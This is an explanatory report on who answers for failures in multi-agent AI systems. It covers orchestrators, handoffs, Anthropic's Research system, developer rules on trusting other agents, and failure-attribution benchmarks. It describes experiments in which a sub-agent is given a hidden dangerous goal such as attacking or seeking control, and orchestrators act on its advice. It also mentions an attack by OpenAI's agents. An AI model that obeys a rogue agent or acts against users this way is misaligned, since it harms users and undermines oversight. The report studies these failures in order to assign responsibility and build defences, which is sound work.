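# Who answers when one AI system directs others: tracing responsibility through orchestration layers

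## What an orchestrator does and what it means to answer for one

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, taking several steps without a person directing each one. An orchestrator is a program or AI model that directs other agents, called sub-agents, by splitting a task among them and combining their results. The orchestration layer consists of the orchestrator and the rules, permissions, messages and shared services it relies on.

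Companies sell such systems for research, programming and customer service, and several firms usually contribute to each one. The model developer trains the AI model that an orchestrator or sub-agent runs on. The deployer uses the finished system under its own authority. Other firms may have written the orchestrator or supplied a sub-agent. When the system causes harm, the fault may lie in the orchestrator's design, in one agent, in the way the agents interact or in the deployer's choices, and it can be hard to tell which.

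### From goal to answer

The AI company Anthropic published sample code for the basic design in December 2024. In its *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a central language model assigns tasks to worker models and merges their output. A companion guide, *Building effective agents*, explains that this differs from running several models side by side because the orchestrator works out the subtasks from the request. In programming, for example, nobody can predict how many files a change will affect. The people who build an orchestrator therefore do not see or approve the plan it will make for a particular customer's request.

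Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) includes a sample program in which the developer creates a manager, a researcher and a coder. The developer asks the manager to compare the energy use of three AI models, estimate the carbon dioxide and recommend the most efficient model for each type of task. The manager draws up a plan, then assigns the search for figures to the researcher and the arithmetic to the coder. Each assignment has to come with context, such as what the figures are for, and with permissions. In this sample, only the coder has a tool for running code. After every round, the manager checks a ledger of progress and can reset and plan again if the team has stalled. Finally, it combines the results into one answer and stops.

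The developer sets three limits in advance: ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Microsoft writes, "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." The line is marketing, but it fairly describes how little the developer has decided before the run begins. Anthropic's Research system, a commercial product, has the same general structure.

Verbs like "plan" and "check" are shorthand here. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also use them in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute. They warn that an agent "plans" only in the sense that its output would count as planning if a person had written it.

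### Chains of handoffs and groups of peers

Many systems have no central orchestrator. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, information or permission to another, and in some designs control of the whole job moves with it. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, the first design choice is which agent owns the final answer that the user sees. A manager that calls specialists as tools keeps control of the reply, whereas after a handoff the specialist answers the user directly.

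Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes an online shop with four agents, for triage, orders, returns and fraud. The returns agent can pass a customer to the orders agent and get the customer back. It can also pass a suspicious request to the fraud agent, which can't pass it on. The developer defines these routes and the software enforces them, but the agents choose among them during the conversation, guided by a short description of each route. The description "Suspected return fraud or abuse" therefore strongly influences which customers are sent to the fraud agent. In the Python version, any agent can hand off to any other if the developer defines no routes, so leaving them undefined is also a design decision, whether or not the developer realizes it.

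When agents work as peers, none of them has the whole task. Reid and colleagues describe a "swarm" whose members divide a common goal among themselves. They also describe a looser arrangement in which each agent has its own standing job, such as personnel, finance or IT support, and deals with the others when their work overlaps.

The choice between these designs affects how easily anyone can reconstruct a failure. The delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs from the person who asked for something to the agent that acted. With a central orchestrator the chain is usually short and runs through one program. With successive handoffs it may be long, and among peers there may be no single chain to follow. But if a central orchestrator splits the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, as Reid and colleagues point out, the mistake affects everything downstream, and the sub-agents generally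 cannot see enough of the task to notice.

### Accountability, liability and causal responsibility

"Responsible" can mean having caused something, as a storm causes a flood, or having to answer for it, as a minister answers for flood defences. Causal responsibility is the extent to which a component's behaviour brought about an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame. Software can have it, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it. But the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, returns to this analogy for machine learning. The bullet contributes to the death but cannot explain its part in it.

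Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Bovens, gives the standard account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. By this standard, publishing its agents' logs makes a company transparent, which helps, but does not make it accountable.

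The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* recounts an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that the agent itself could be accountable, because people can correct a misbehaving program or delete it. Deborah Johnson replied that treating programs as moral agents draws attention away from the humans who design and deploy them, and leaves open who should make amends. For practical purposes, Johnson's argument is stronger, because deleting an agent compensates nobody.

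Liability is accountability that a court can enforce, usually through damages or orders. Nissenbaum warned against relying on liability alone, because once someone is found to pay, everyone else may feel excused, even though accountability can apply to everyone who had a part in the harm. Neither liability nor accountability closely follows causation. Cooper and colleagues observe that the accountable party may not have directly caused the harm, and may be chosen for its wealth, its rank or its ability to explain what happened.

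### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to an old difficulty of government. Many officials contribute in many ways to a decision and no one of them controls it, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought the two usual remedies, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

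Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in the 1990s. Companies build software without putting any one person in charge of every decision, separate teams write separate modules, each system depends on others, and the hardware may also be at fault. The immediate cause of an accident is therefore often far removed from the relevant decision. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning adds another layer, because developers now build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of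 many people.

Orchestration also divides up knowledge. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes an orchestrator that has nominal authority but little view of a sub-agent's reasoning, and a sub-agent that controls the act but lacks the wider context. In a human hierarchy, the chain of command settles who bears final responsibility, but Solozobov finds no equivalent among agents. A trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool uses and results in a run, can show what happened, but the grounds on which an agent was allowed to act are often in instructions and working memory that the system later discards. Solozobov rated four types of decision system on six kinds of evidence that an investigator would want. Systems built on fixed rules routinely produced five of the six in full, while agent systems produced none in full. These ratings are one researcher's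 analysis of designs, not measurements of running systems. Solozobov also proposes records that would fill many of the gaps.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that none of the developers, deployers and tool suppliers involved has a complete view of the risks either, because control and knowledge are so dispersed among them. Testing each part separately does not solve this. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent, working as intended, acts on the forecast and places rush orders for 105,000 units' worth of material. The first agent made the error, but the manufacturer faces the bill because the second acted on it. Agents can also produce emergent effects, which are outcomes of their interaction that none of them would have produced alone, and in those cases there may be no faulty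 agent.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view of how far this excuses people. Every system of accountability assumes that for each serious outcome, someone was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear responsibility for it. The paper proves that, in a formal model of humans and AI agents working together, this is no longer guaranteed once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. The proof doesn't show whether actual deployments resemble the model, or whether the outcome is the right thing to ask about.

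Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people who had the knowledge and power to change a flawed structure, but left it as it was, may be responsible for the resulting harm. They need not have foreseen the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson also rejects the excuse that "someone else would have done it", since it would excuse everyone. Because structures have many designers, some of them long gone, Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance, with a duty to watch the structure and change it or recommend changes. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reason similarly about agents. If an agent deletes a company's live database, some person defined its permissions and some person authorised its deployment, and the word "autonomous" tends to hide both. This seems right for most systems now on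 sale. It is hard to find a single culprit when many people were involved, but usually someone could have built the system differently.

### A shop, a vendor and a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop illustrates the difficulty. It deploys a customer-service orchestrator bought from a vendor. The orchestrator runs on a model developer's model and calls an agent belonging to a separate refund firm to handle refunds. This setup is plausible, since Anthropic lists refunds among the actions that support agents can carry out, and Microsoft (2026) describes teams that build separate agents for orders, inventory and customer profiles and connect them through a coordinator.

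The vendor's specification requires the orchestrator to pass on the customer number of whoever is in the conversation. The refund firm's specification requires its agent to pay the account stored under the number it receives. This works for most orders, but a gift involves two customers. When the recipient of a vase reports that it arrived broken, the orchestrator sends the recipient's number, and the refund agent pays the recipient, who didn't buy it. Over one weekend, 300 refunds go to the wrong person this way. The orchestrator's last check compares each refund with the price of the item, and all the amounts are correct. Each part has met its own specification, but neither specification required the refund to go to the person who paid.

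An intervention point is a place in the orchestration layer where a person or an automatic check can refuse, change or stop work. There were five in the shop's system:

- Dispatch, when the orchestrator chooses a sub-agent and sends it a task. The shop could have required a member of staff to approve refunds on gifts. Microsoft's framework, for one, lets developers mark a tool so that work pauses for human review before the tool runs.
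- Handoff, when the task and its context change hands. The vendor could have sent the payer's number along with the request, or the refund firm could have refused requests that lacked it.
- Shared services, meaning the databases, payment systems, message boards and stores of passwords that several agents use. A payment system that rejects refunds to any account other than the one that paid would have blocked the error, whichever agent made the request.
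- Combination of results. The orchestrator could have compared payee with payer before it reported success. By then the money has gone, so a check here helps the next customer more than this one.
- Halting the whole run. A cap on the number of rounds would have done nothing, because each conversation was short and looked normal. Someone had to be watching the refunds in total, with the power to switch off every conversation at once.

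Different companies control these points. The shop can require approvals and shut the system down, but it probably cannot rewrite the message between the vendor's software and the refund firm's. The company that could fix the problem most easily may therefore be one the customer has never heard of.

That is why it helps to put four separate questions to any case of this kind, and to expect four different answers.

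1. Who designed the orchestration? The vendor wrote the rule about customer numbers, and the shop connected the system to a business that sells gifts.
2. Who could see what it was doing? The vendor may hold the conversations and the refund firm the payments. Unless somebody puts the two records side by side, neither looks wrong.
3. Who could have stopped it? The shop could have, at any moment of the weekend, had it known. The refund firm could have declined to pay.
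4. Who is asked to answer? The person who paid for the vase will write to the shop, since the shop's is the only one of the four names on the receipt.

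## A product with a lead agent and sub-agents: Anthropic's Research system

Research is a feature of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that answers broad questions by searching the web, the customer's Google Workspace and other services the customer has connected. Anthropic trains the models, wrote the orchestrator and runs the product, whereas the imaginary shop bought its orchestrator from one firm and its refund service from another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025, openly describes what went wrong during development, so many of the failures can be matched to a decision that somebody made.

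### From a question to a cited report

Anthropic calls the orchestrator the lead agent. When a user asks a question, the lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan in a separate memory. The model can hold only 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) at a time, so without the saved copy it could lose the plan during a long run. The lead agent then writes a task for each sub-agent and starts three to five sub-agents at once.

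Each sub-agent searches, assesses the results, searches again to fill the gaps and sends the lead agent a summary of its findings. The lead agent decides whether it has enough and, if not, changes its strategy or starts more sub-agents. When it has enough, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which matches the claims in the report to specific places in the documents. The user then receives the report with its citations.

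Sub-agents condense their findings largely so that the system can cover far more text than one model could hold. As a result, the lead agent may never receive information that a sub-agent left out. Anthropic compares this danger to a "game of telephone" and suggests that sub-agents save some kinds of work, such as code or reports, directly to files and send the lead agent only a reference.

Anthropic's staff had largely decided that the lead agent would divide a question, although the agent decides how to do so. In his blog post *Anthropic* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes an instruction from Anthropic's published prompts that the lead agent "MUST" create several sub-agents in parallel at the start unless the question is straightforward.

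### What the extra agents bought

In Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

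The team also used far more computing, probably several times as many tokens as the single agent it was compared with. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic attributes the advantage of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they can devote to a question. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% result is therefore good evidence that the product can do more than one agent working alone, but weaker evidence that dividing the work is better than giving a single agent the same number of tokens.

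Anthropic also said that, as of 2025, the design did not suit jobs in which all the agents need the same background or each depends on what the others are doing. It included most programming in this group.

### Early failures and the choices behind them

The early versions failed in ways that a human manager would recognise. In one case, the lead agent assigned research on "the semiconductor shortage" with little further guidance. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had interpreted its instruction reasonably, so a trace of any one of them would have shown competent research. The fault would have appeared only when somebody compared the three assignments.

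The table sets Anthropic's reported failures against five choices that belong to whoever designs an orchestrator.

| The designer's choice | Early failure | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| How to describe tasks | Sub-agents misread short instructions, repeated one another's searches and left gaps | Each task needs a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries |
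| How many agents to allow | The system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions | The prompt ties the number of agents to the difficulty of the question |
| What each agent may use | Agents chose the wrong tools | Rules for choosing tools, and clearer descriptions of them |
| What to check before combining results | Agents preferred pages written to rank high in search engines over academic papers | Guidance on the quality of sources |
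| When to stop | Agents kept going when they had enough, or hunted for sources that did not exist | Budgets for effort |

The fourth row is the least obvious. The system's last check, the citation agent, only showed where each claim came from, so a false claim from a poor website could still carry an accurate citation. Anthropic had another AI model grade finished reports, partly on the quality of their sources, but it was human testers who noticed that the system tended to choose poor websites.

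Agents also distracted each other with constant updates, a failure that concerns what agents may send each other during a run. In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, sub-agents could not coordinate with one another.

Anthropic made most of these repairs in the prompts. Under these prompts, finding a simple fact should take one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison should take two to four sub-agents, and complex research may take more than ten. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, the published prompt also limits the lead agent to 20 sub-agents "unless strictly necessary". Microsoft's sample program sets its ten-round limit in software, but a limit written into a prompt depends on the model following it. Anthropic's limit also leaves the model to judge what is necessary.

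AI also did some of the design work. Anthropic built an agent that tried out faulty tools dozens of times and rewrote their descriptions, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. If one of those descriptions later misleads an agent, no employee will have written it, but Anthropic still chose to use it and could have had somebody read it first.

A few failures don't come from any single choice. Small changes to the lead agent can alter the sub-agents' behaviour in ways that Anthropic's engineers could not predict. This unpredictability does not excuse the designer under Thompson's test, because Anthropic itself has said publicly that such mistakes are likely.

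### Watching a run and interrupting it

At first, users complained that Research was missing obvious information and Anthropic's engineers couldn't see why. The agents might have searched for the wrong words, picked bad sources or run into a broken tool, and they could take different steps each time they got the same question. Anthropic then added full tracing to the live product, which let its engineers find the causes systematically. The engineers also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, but they don't monitor the contents of individual conversations, to protect customers' privacy, so the customer may be the only person who has read a faulty report.

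An investigator would also need to know which version of the system produced the report. Research runs almost continuously, so Anthropic moves users to a new version gradually while keeping the old one running. During the changeover, two customers who ask the same question may get different orchestrators.

In the June 2025 design, the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole run. It could not redirect sub-agents while they worked. It could only guide them when it wrote their tasks and correct their work when the findings came back. Anthropic expected to let agents run more independently in future, and warned that this would make it harder to keep errors from spreading among them.

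Research mostly reads and reports, so a bad run usually just wastes the customer's time and perhaps leaves them with a wrong belief. The same design is riskier when the sub-agents can change things.

### Anthropic's multi-agent products since 2025

Programming, which Anthropic had called a poor fit, became a major use of sub-agents. Course slides from UT Austin describe an Anthropic experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. Over two weeks and about 2,000 sessions, they produced roughly 100,000 lines of code for under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, but the code it generated was inefficient. According to the slides, one unfinished piece of work can hold up all 16 agents.

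Anthropic has become more cautious in its advice to customers. *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better. Some teams spent months on elaborate designs, then found that a better prompt for a single agent would have been enough.

Claude Code, the company's programming product, uses software settings to control some of the sub-agent behavior that Research controlled through prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, each built-in sub-agent inherits the permission rules of the conversation that started it, and most have a restricted set of tools. The one that searches code can read files but not change them, so if it misunderstands its task, it may return a bad answer but can't delete any files.

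Customers can now design part of the orchestration. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a customer can define a subagent once, such as a security reviewer or a test writer, and Claude will then pass work to it whenever a task matches its description. As in Microsoft's online shop, a careless description would send the subagent the wrong work, but here the customer is the one who wrote the description.

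People who must approve dozens of actions one by one tend to stop reading the requests, so Claude Code offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before work begins and can still step in later. Anthropic describes this as moving oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy, and adds that sub-agents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer the work. A user who approves a plan has agreed to its goals but may not know what instructions the lead agent will write for its sub-agents.

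### What developers tell their models about other agents

Developers also try to shape delegation through training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train its models. It defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, which generally gets the most trust, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use them. Claude should also consider the interests of other people affected, though it does not act on their behalf.

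Under Anthropic's constitution, an AI model can be a principal. When Claude directs sub-agents, it has the same role towards them that a business or user has towards Claude. Claude should treat their output, and instructions from any agent that is not one of its principals, as information to assess. If an agent without the authority to approve an action says that someone else has approved it, Claude should treat the message as a report and check it against other evidence, especially if the action could do lasting harm. Claude also remains responsible for its own conduct within a larger system. If the agents around it, even copies of itself, drift towards something harmful, it should refuse to join in and tell a human if it can.

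OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source in its late 2025 editions. OpenAI's own rules outrank those of the developer who built the product, which outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. So when a manager agent calls a specialist as a tool, the specialist's answer is only information, including any statement that the user has approved something. A model working with little supervision should also keep to an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask.

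The two companies agree that a sub-agent cannot give its orchestrator orders, but they differ more in method. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, while granting that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. OpenAI's ranking gives an investigator something definite to look for in a trace, namely which message an instruction came in. But the ranking depends on the software labelling messages correctly, so it offers no protection if a handoff presents one agent's words to the next as the user's.

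Accountability in Bovens's sense requires possible consequences, so telling a model that it remains responsible does not make it accountable. The instruction is a target for training, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always meet it. The instruction may still help outsiders hold Anthropic to account, because they can compare a model's conduct with what the company said it intended. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, described in a later section, shows why it matters whether agents obey one another.

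### How well models delegate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can divide up work competently, which published rules do not show. It used eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each, including downloading the right files from a confusing archive, finding the cause of a software failure and filling in a table from web searches. The orchestrator could see only part of the material and could not use tools or answer by itself. It had to create sub-agents, choose a model for each from a fixed list and combine their results.

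The ten orchestrators' average scores ranged from 25.2 out of 100, for a small Qwen model, to 50.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came first on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5. Nearly all of them failed at finding the cause of a software failure, a task on which GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 10. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the scores are probably out of date.

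Gao and colleagues also ran some models alone, but most were weaker than the orchestrators. However, they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both ways, and its average rose from 23.8 alone to 33.1 as an orchestrator. It made large gains on long documents and web searches, but did worse with sub-agents at downloading files and finding the cause of failures. This fits Anthropic's advice that extra agents help with some jobs and hinder others.

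Another AI model then graded how well each orchestrator had divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining was consistently the weakest step, especially for the less capable models. The sub-agents can't correct mistakes here, because they have already finished and none of them has seen the others' work. An orchestrator can therefore produce a bad result from good answers, and anyone who examines only the sub-agents will find nothing wrong.

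On five of the eight tasks, spending more did not necessarily bring better results, and running the most agents at once did not save the most time. Giving the orchestrator notes from earlier runs did improve results, raising GPT-5.4's score for finding the cause of failures from 10.0 to 16.4. The most valuable notes described what each sub-agent's model was good at. Experiments in a later section show that a coordinator can pass on safety instructions in much the same way.

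### Evidence and labels

If knowing which model it is dealing with helps an orchestrator, the orchestrator may also come to rely on the model's name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using eight orchestrators from four companies. They ran the orchestrators in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and sub-agents. Not every orchestrator ran in every harness, so they tested 16 systems in total.

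In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator had four sub-agents. The researchers gave one of them a hidden, dangerous goal, such as ignoring risks, carrying out an attack or seeking more control. The other three worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent, which might give its model, its tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Sometimes the label was false. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every harmful change went through a sub-agent it had authorised.

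When another sub-agent contradicted the dangerous advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in an average of 72.0% of runs across the 16 systems. The rates ranged from 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the dangerous sub-agent kept its authority after such a contradiction. When the orchestrator could consult as few sub-agents as it liked, contradicting evidence was missing from 73.2% of tasks.

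The orchestrator obtained the dangerous sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on what the system did. The dangerous answer determined its actions in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the label alone, but the mix of models behind the labels also varied, apparently not independently. Each of the 30 scenarios has exactly 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of the seven ways of labelling, three dangerous goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. In the examples the paper prints, the mix of models changes along with the label. The direction of the effect is plausible, but some of its size may come from the change of models.

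When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of cases but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before any agent acted, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

These results bear more directly on OpenAI's rules than on Anthropic's, because none of the orchestrators was a Claude model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted on the contradicted advice in 48.6% of the relevant runs in one harness and 55.4% in another. It may have treated the advice as information rather than as an order, as both companies ask, and still believed the wrong sub-agent.

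The researchers tried three defences on one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm left at the end of the run rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three, perhaps because a verified name made the dangerous sub-agent more convincing. Requiring a check before any action helped in two harnesses, but in one of them more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds.

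The check helped little in the third harness, OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often had no safer answer to check against. Even when OpenClaw had started every sub-agent the orchestrator asked for, the orchestrator could see a safer answer in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in the OpenCode harness. The developer of a harness can therefore weaken a safeguard that somebody else has added to the orchestrator. The model also mattered. Within OpenClaw, an orchestrator running on GLM-5.2 could see a safer answer in 61.0% of tasks and one running on MiniMax-M2.5 in 7.0%, so the developers of the harness and of the model would each have some reason to blame the other.

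## Experiments on tracing a failure to one agent

When the developers of a harness and of a model blame each other for a failure, somebody has to read the trace. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the trace of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. Most of them want to debug software faster rather than settle legal disputes. But to mark an answer right or wrong, they need a rule about which mistake counts, and their rules can give different agents for the same run.

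### The earliest decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rule for tracing a failed run to one agent. An agent's mistake is a "decisive error" if replacing it with the correct action would have made the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

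Picking the earliest error is a convention. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method, argues that the decisive error is worth finding because it is the most useful place to make a repair. That is a good reason for a developer who has time to fix one thing, but a weaker reason for making one agent's owner pay. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the convention.

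Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to 184 failed runs, a dataset they named Who&When. The runs came from 127 systems. A program had assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team led by an orchestrator. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and debated those until they all agreed.

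The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. When it read one step at a time, it found the right step in 14.2%. No method achieved both. On the automatically built systems, reading the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing. On the longest Magentic-One logs (93 to 130 steps), every method scored close to zero.

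The methods did better when their results were totaled across runs. All of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most Magentic-One failures. A developer can use that tally to decide what to improve, but a customer can't use it to find out what went wrong in a particular run.

### What the agents had in front of them

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that incomplete logs are part of the reason failures are hard to trace. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, such as its prompt, its settings and the messages it could see. By their analysis, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the cases. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes the agents' inputs and software for rerunning each system.

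With the full trace, an investigating agent based on GPT-4o named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the same model scored 54% and 17%. Seeing what each agent was working from nearly doubled its success at finding the step, so in the imaginary shop, either the vendor or the refund firm could weaken an investigation by withholding its records.

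Chen and colleagues also use a different rule. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run is still recoverable until the checker lets the error through, so they blame the checker. Under the 2025 rule, the blame would stay with the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step would also have saved the run.

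The newer rule is closer to how people think about auditors and safety inspectors, who answer for what they fail to catch. It also makes the result depend on the job descriptions the designer wrote. If the designer never appointed a checker, the blame goes back to the agent that made the mistake, and the result leaves out the designer's omission.

In their most elaborate test, the investigating agent proposed up to three suspects, and the software then replayed the run with a correction at each suspected step. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step to 33.3%. The software checked only the next three steps after each correction, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and even a good correction might not rescue the task. This is a problem for the 2025 definition, which assumes that correcting one step would turn failure into success.

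Failures were hardest to trace early in the run, when orchestrators tend to go wrong. In Magentic-One, the decisive failures clustered in this early period, while the orchestrator was planning and assigning work. The investigating agent found the right step in 52% of cases when the failure came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. A badly divided task may look harmless until a sub-agent fails much later, and the sub-agent then seems the obvious cause.

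### Separating the planner from the executor

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion. In one example, a run had to respect a five-minute limit on walking time. The violation became visible at step 19, but it could have come from the orchestrator's instructions at step 14 or from the web agent's handling of them at step 16.

The CHIEF method uses an AI model to turn the log into a graph. The model divides the run into subtasks, records each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and links steps that depend on one another. It also writes a standard for each subtask, listing what success would have required. CHIEF then works backwards from the end of the run, comparing each subtask with its standard to narrow the search to particular agents and steps.

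CHIEF checks whether each suspected agent had sound inputs. An agent that had sound inputs and still produced an error is at fault. If the error came from upstream and the agents were stuck in a loop, CHIEF compares the planner's successive instructions. It assigns fault to the planner if the planner repeated the same instruction after repeated error messages, and to the executor if the planner kept proposing sensible changes and the executor kept failing. CHIEF traces bad data back to the step that first corrupted it, and clears any agent whose mistake was later corrected.

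When given the correct answer to each task, CHIEF named the right agent in about 77% of Who&When cases. It found the right step in 52.0% of the short, automatically built runs and 29.3% of the longer Magentic-One runs. Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, but they removed the whole final stage at once, so their results don't show how well the comparison of planner and executor works by itself.

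Other researchers have not matched these scores using CHIEF. When Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under one set-up in *CoLFA*, CHIEF did much worse. They used different AI models from Wang and colleagues, which may explain some of the gap, but they were also promoting a rival method, CoLFA. It starts from the final result and traces handoffs and recurring details, such as numbers, back to the agents that supplied them.

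Newer models have also improved without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted several of them, apparently on about half of the Who&When runs. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test on Who&When | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
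|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, CHIEF | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, CHIEF rerun on GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.3 | 41.3 | 56.9 | 10.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, CoLFA on GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.3 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 29.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

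Accuracy in tracing a failure to a specific step has at least doubled since 2025, and on Magentic-One runs it has risen about fivefold. Failures in long runs are still hard to trace. On LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA's best score for identifying the exact step was 23.6%.

Quick gains may be possible. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, and the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of short runs. Prompting the model itself to identify the step was at most 14.3% accurate.

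### When experts disagree

A low score may also mean that the answer key is doubtful. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 failed runs to three experts, who worked separately and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

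Some of this disagreement was about what the agents should have been doing. An analyst who expects them to search the web first might call writing code first a mistake, while another would accept it. When In and colleagues ran AI models several times and ranked steps by how often the models picked them, the rankings agreed with the experts' rankings far better than chance. They conclude that earlier studies underrated the models because they counted only one answer as right.

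Chen and colleagues gave their three annotators an explicit rule and asked them to name one step per run. Before any discussion, the annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A clear rule evidently removes some of the dispute, though someone still has to choose the rule. *ASCon* (2026) avoids the need to pick a single step by allowing several faulty agents in one run, each with its own faulty steps and type of failure.

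### Which comparison, and which outcome

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of how much each agent contributes to a team's results over many tasks. They show that the answer depends on what researchers do to an agent to test its importance, which combinations of agents they test, and what outcome they measure.

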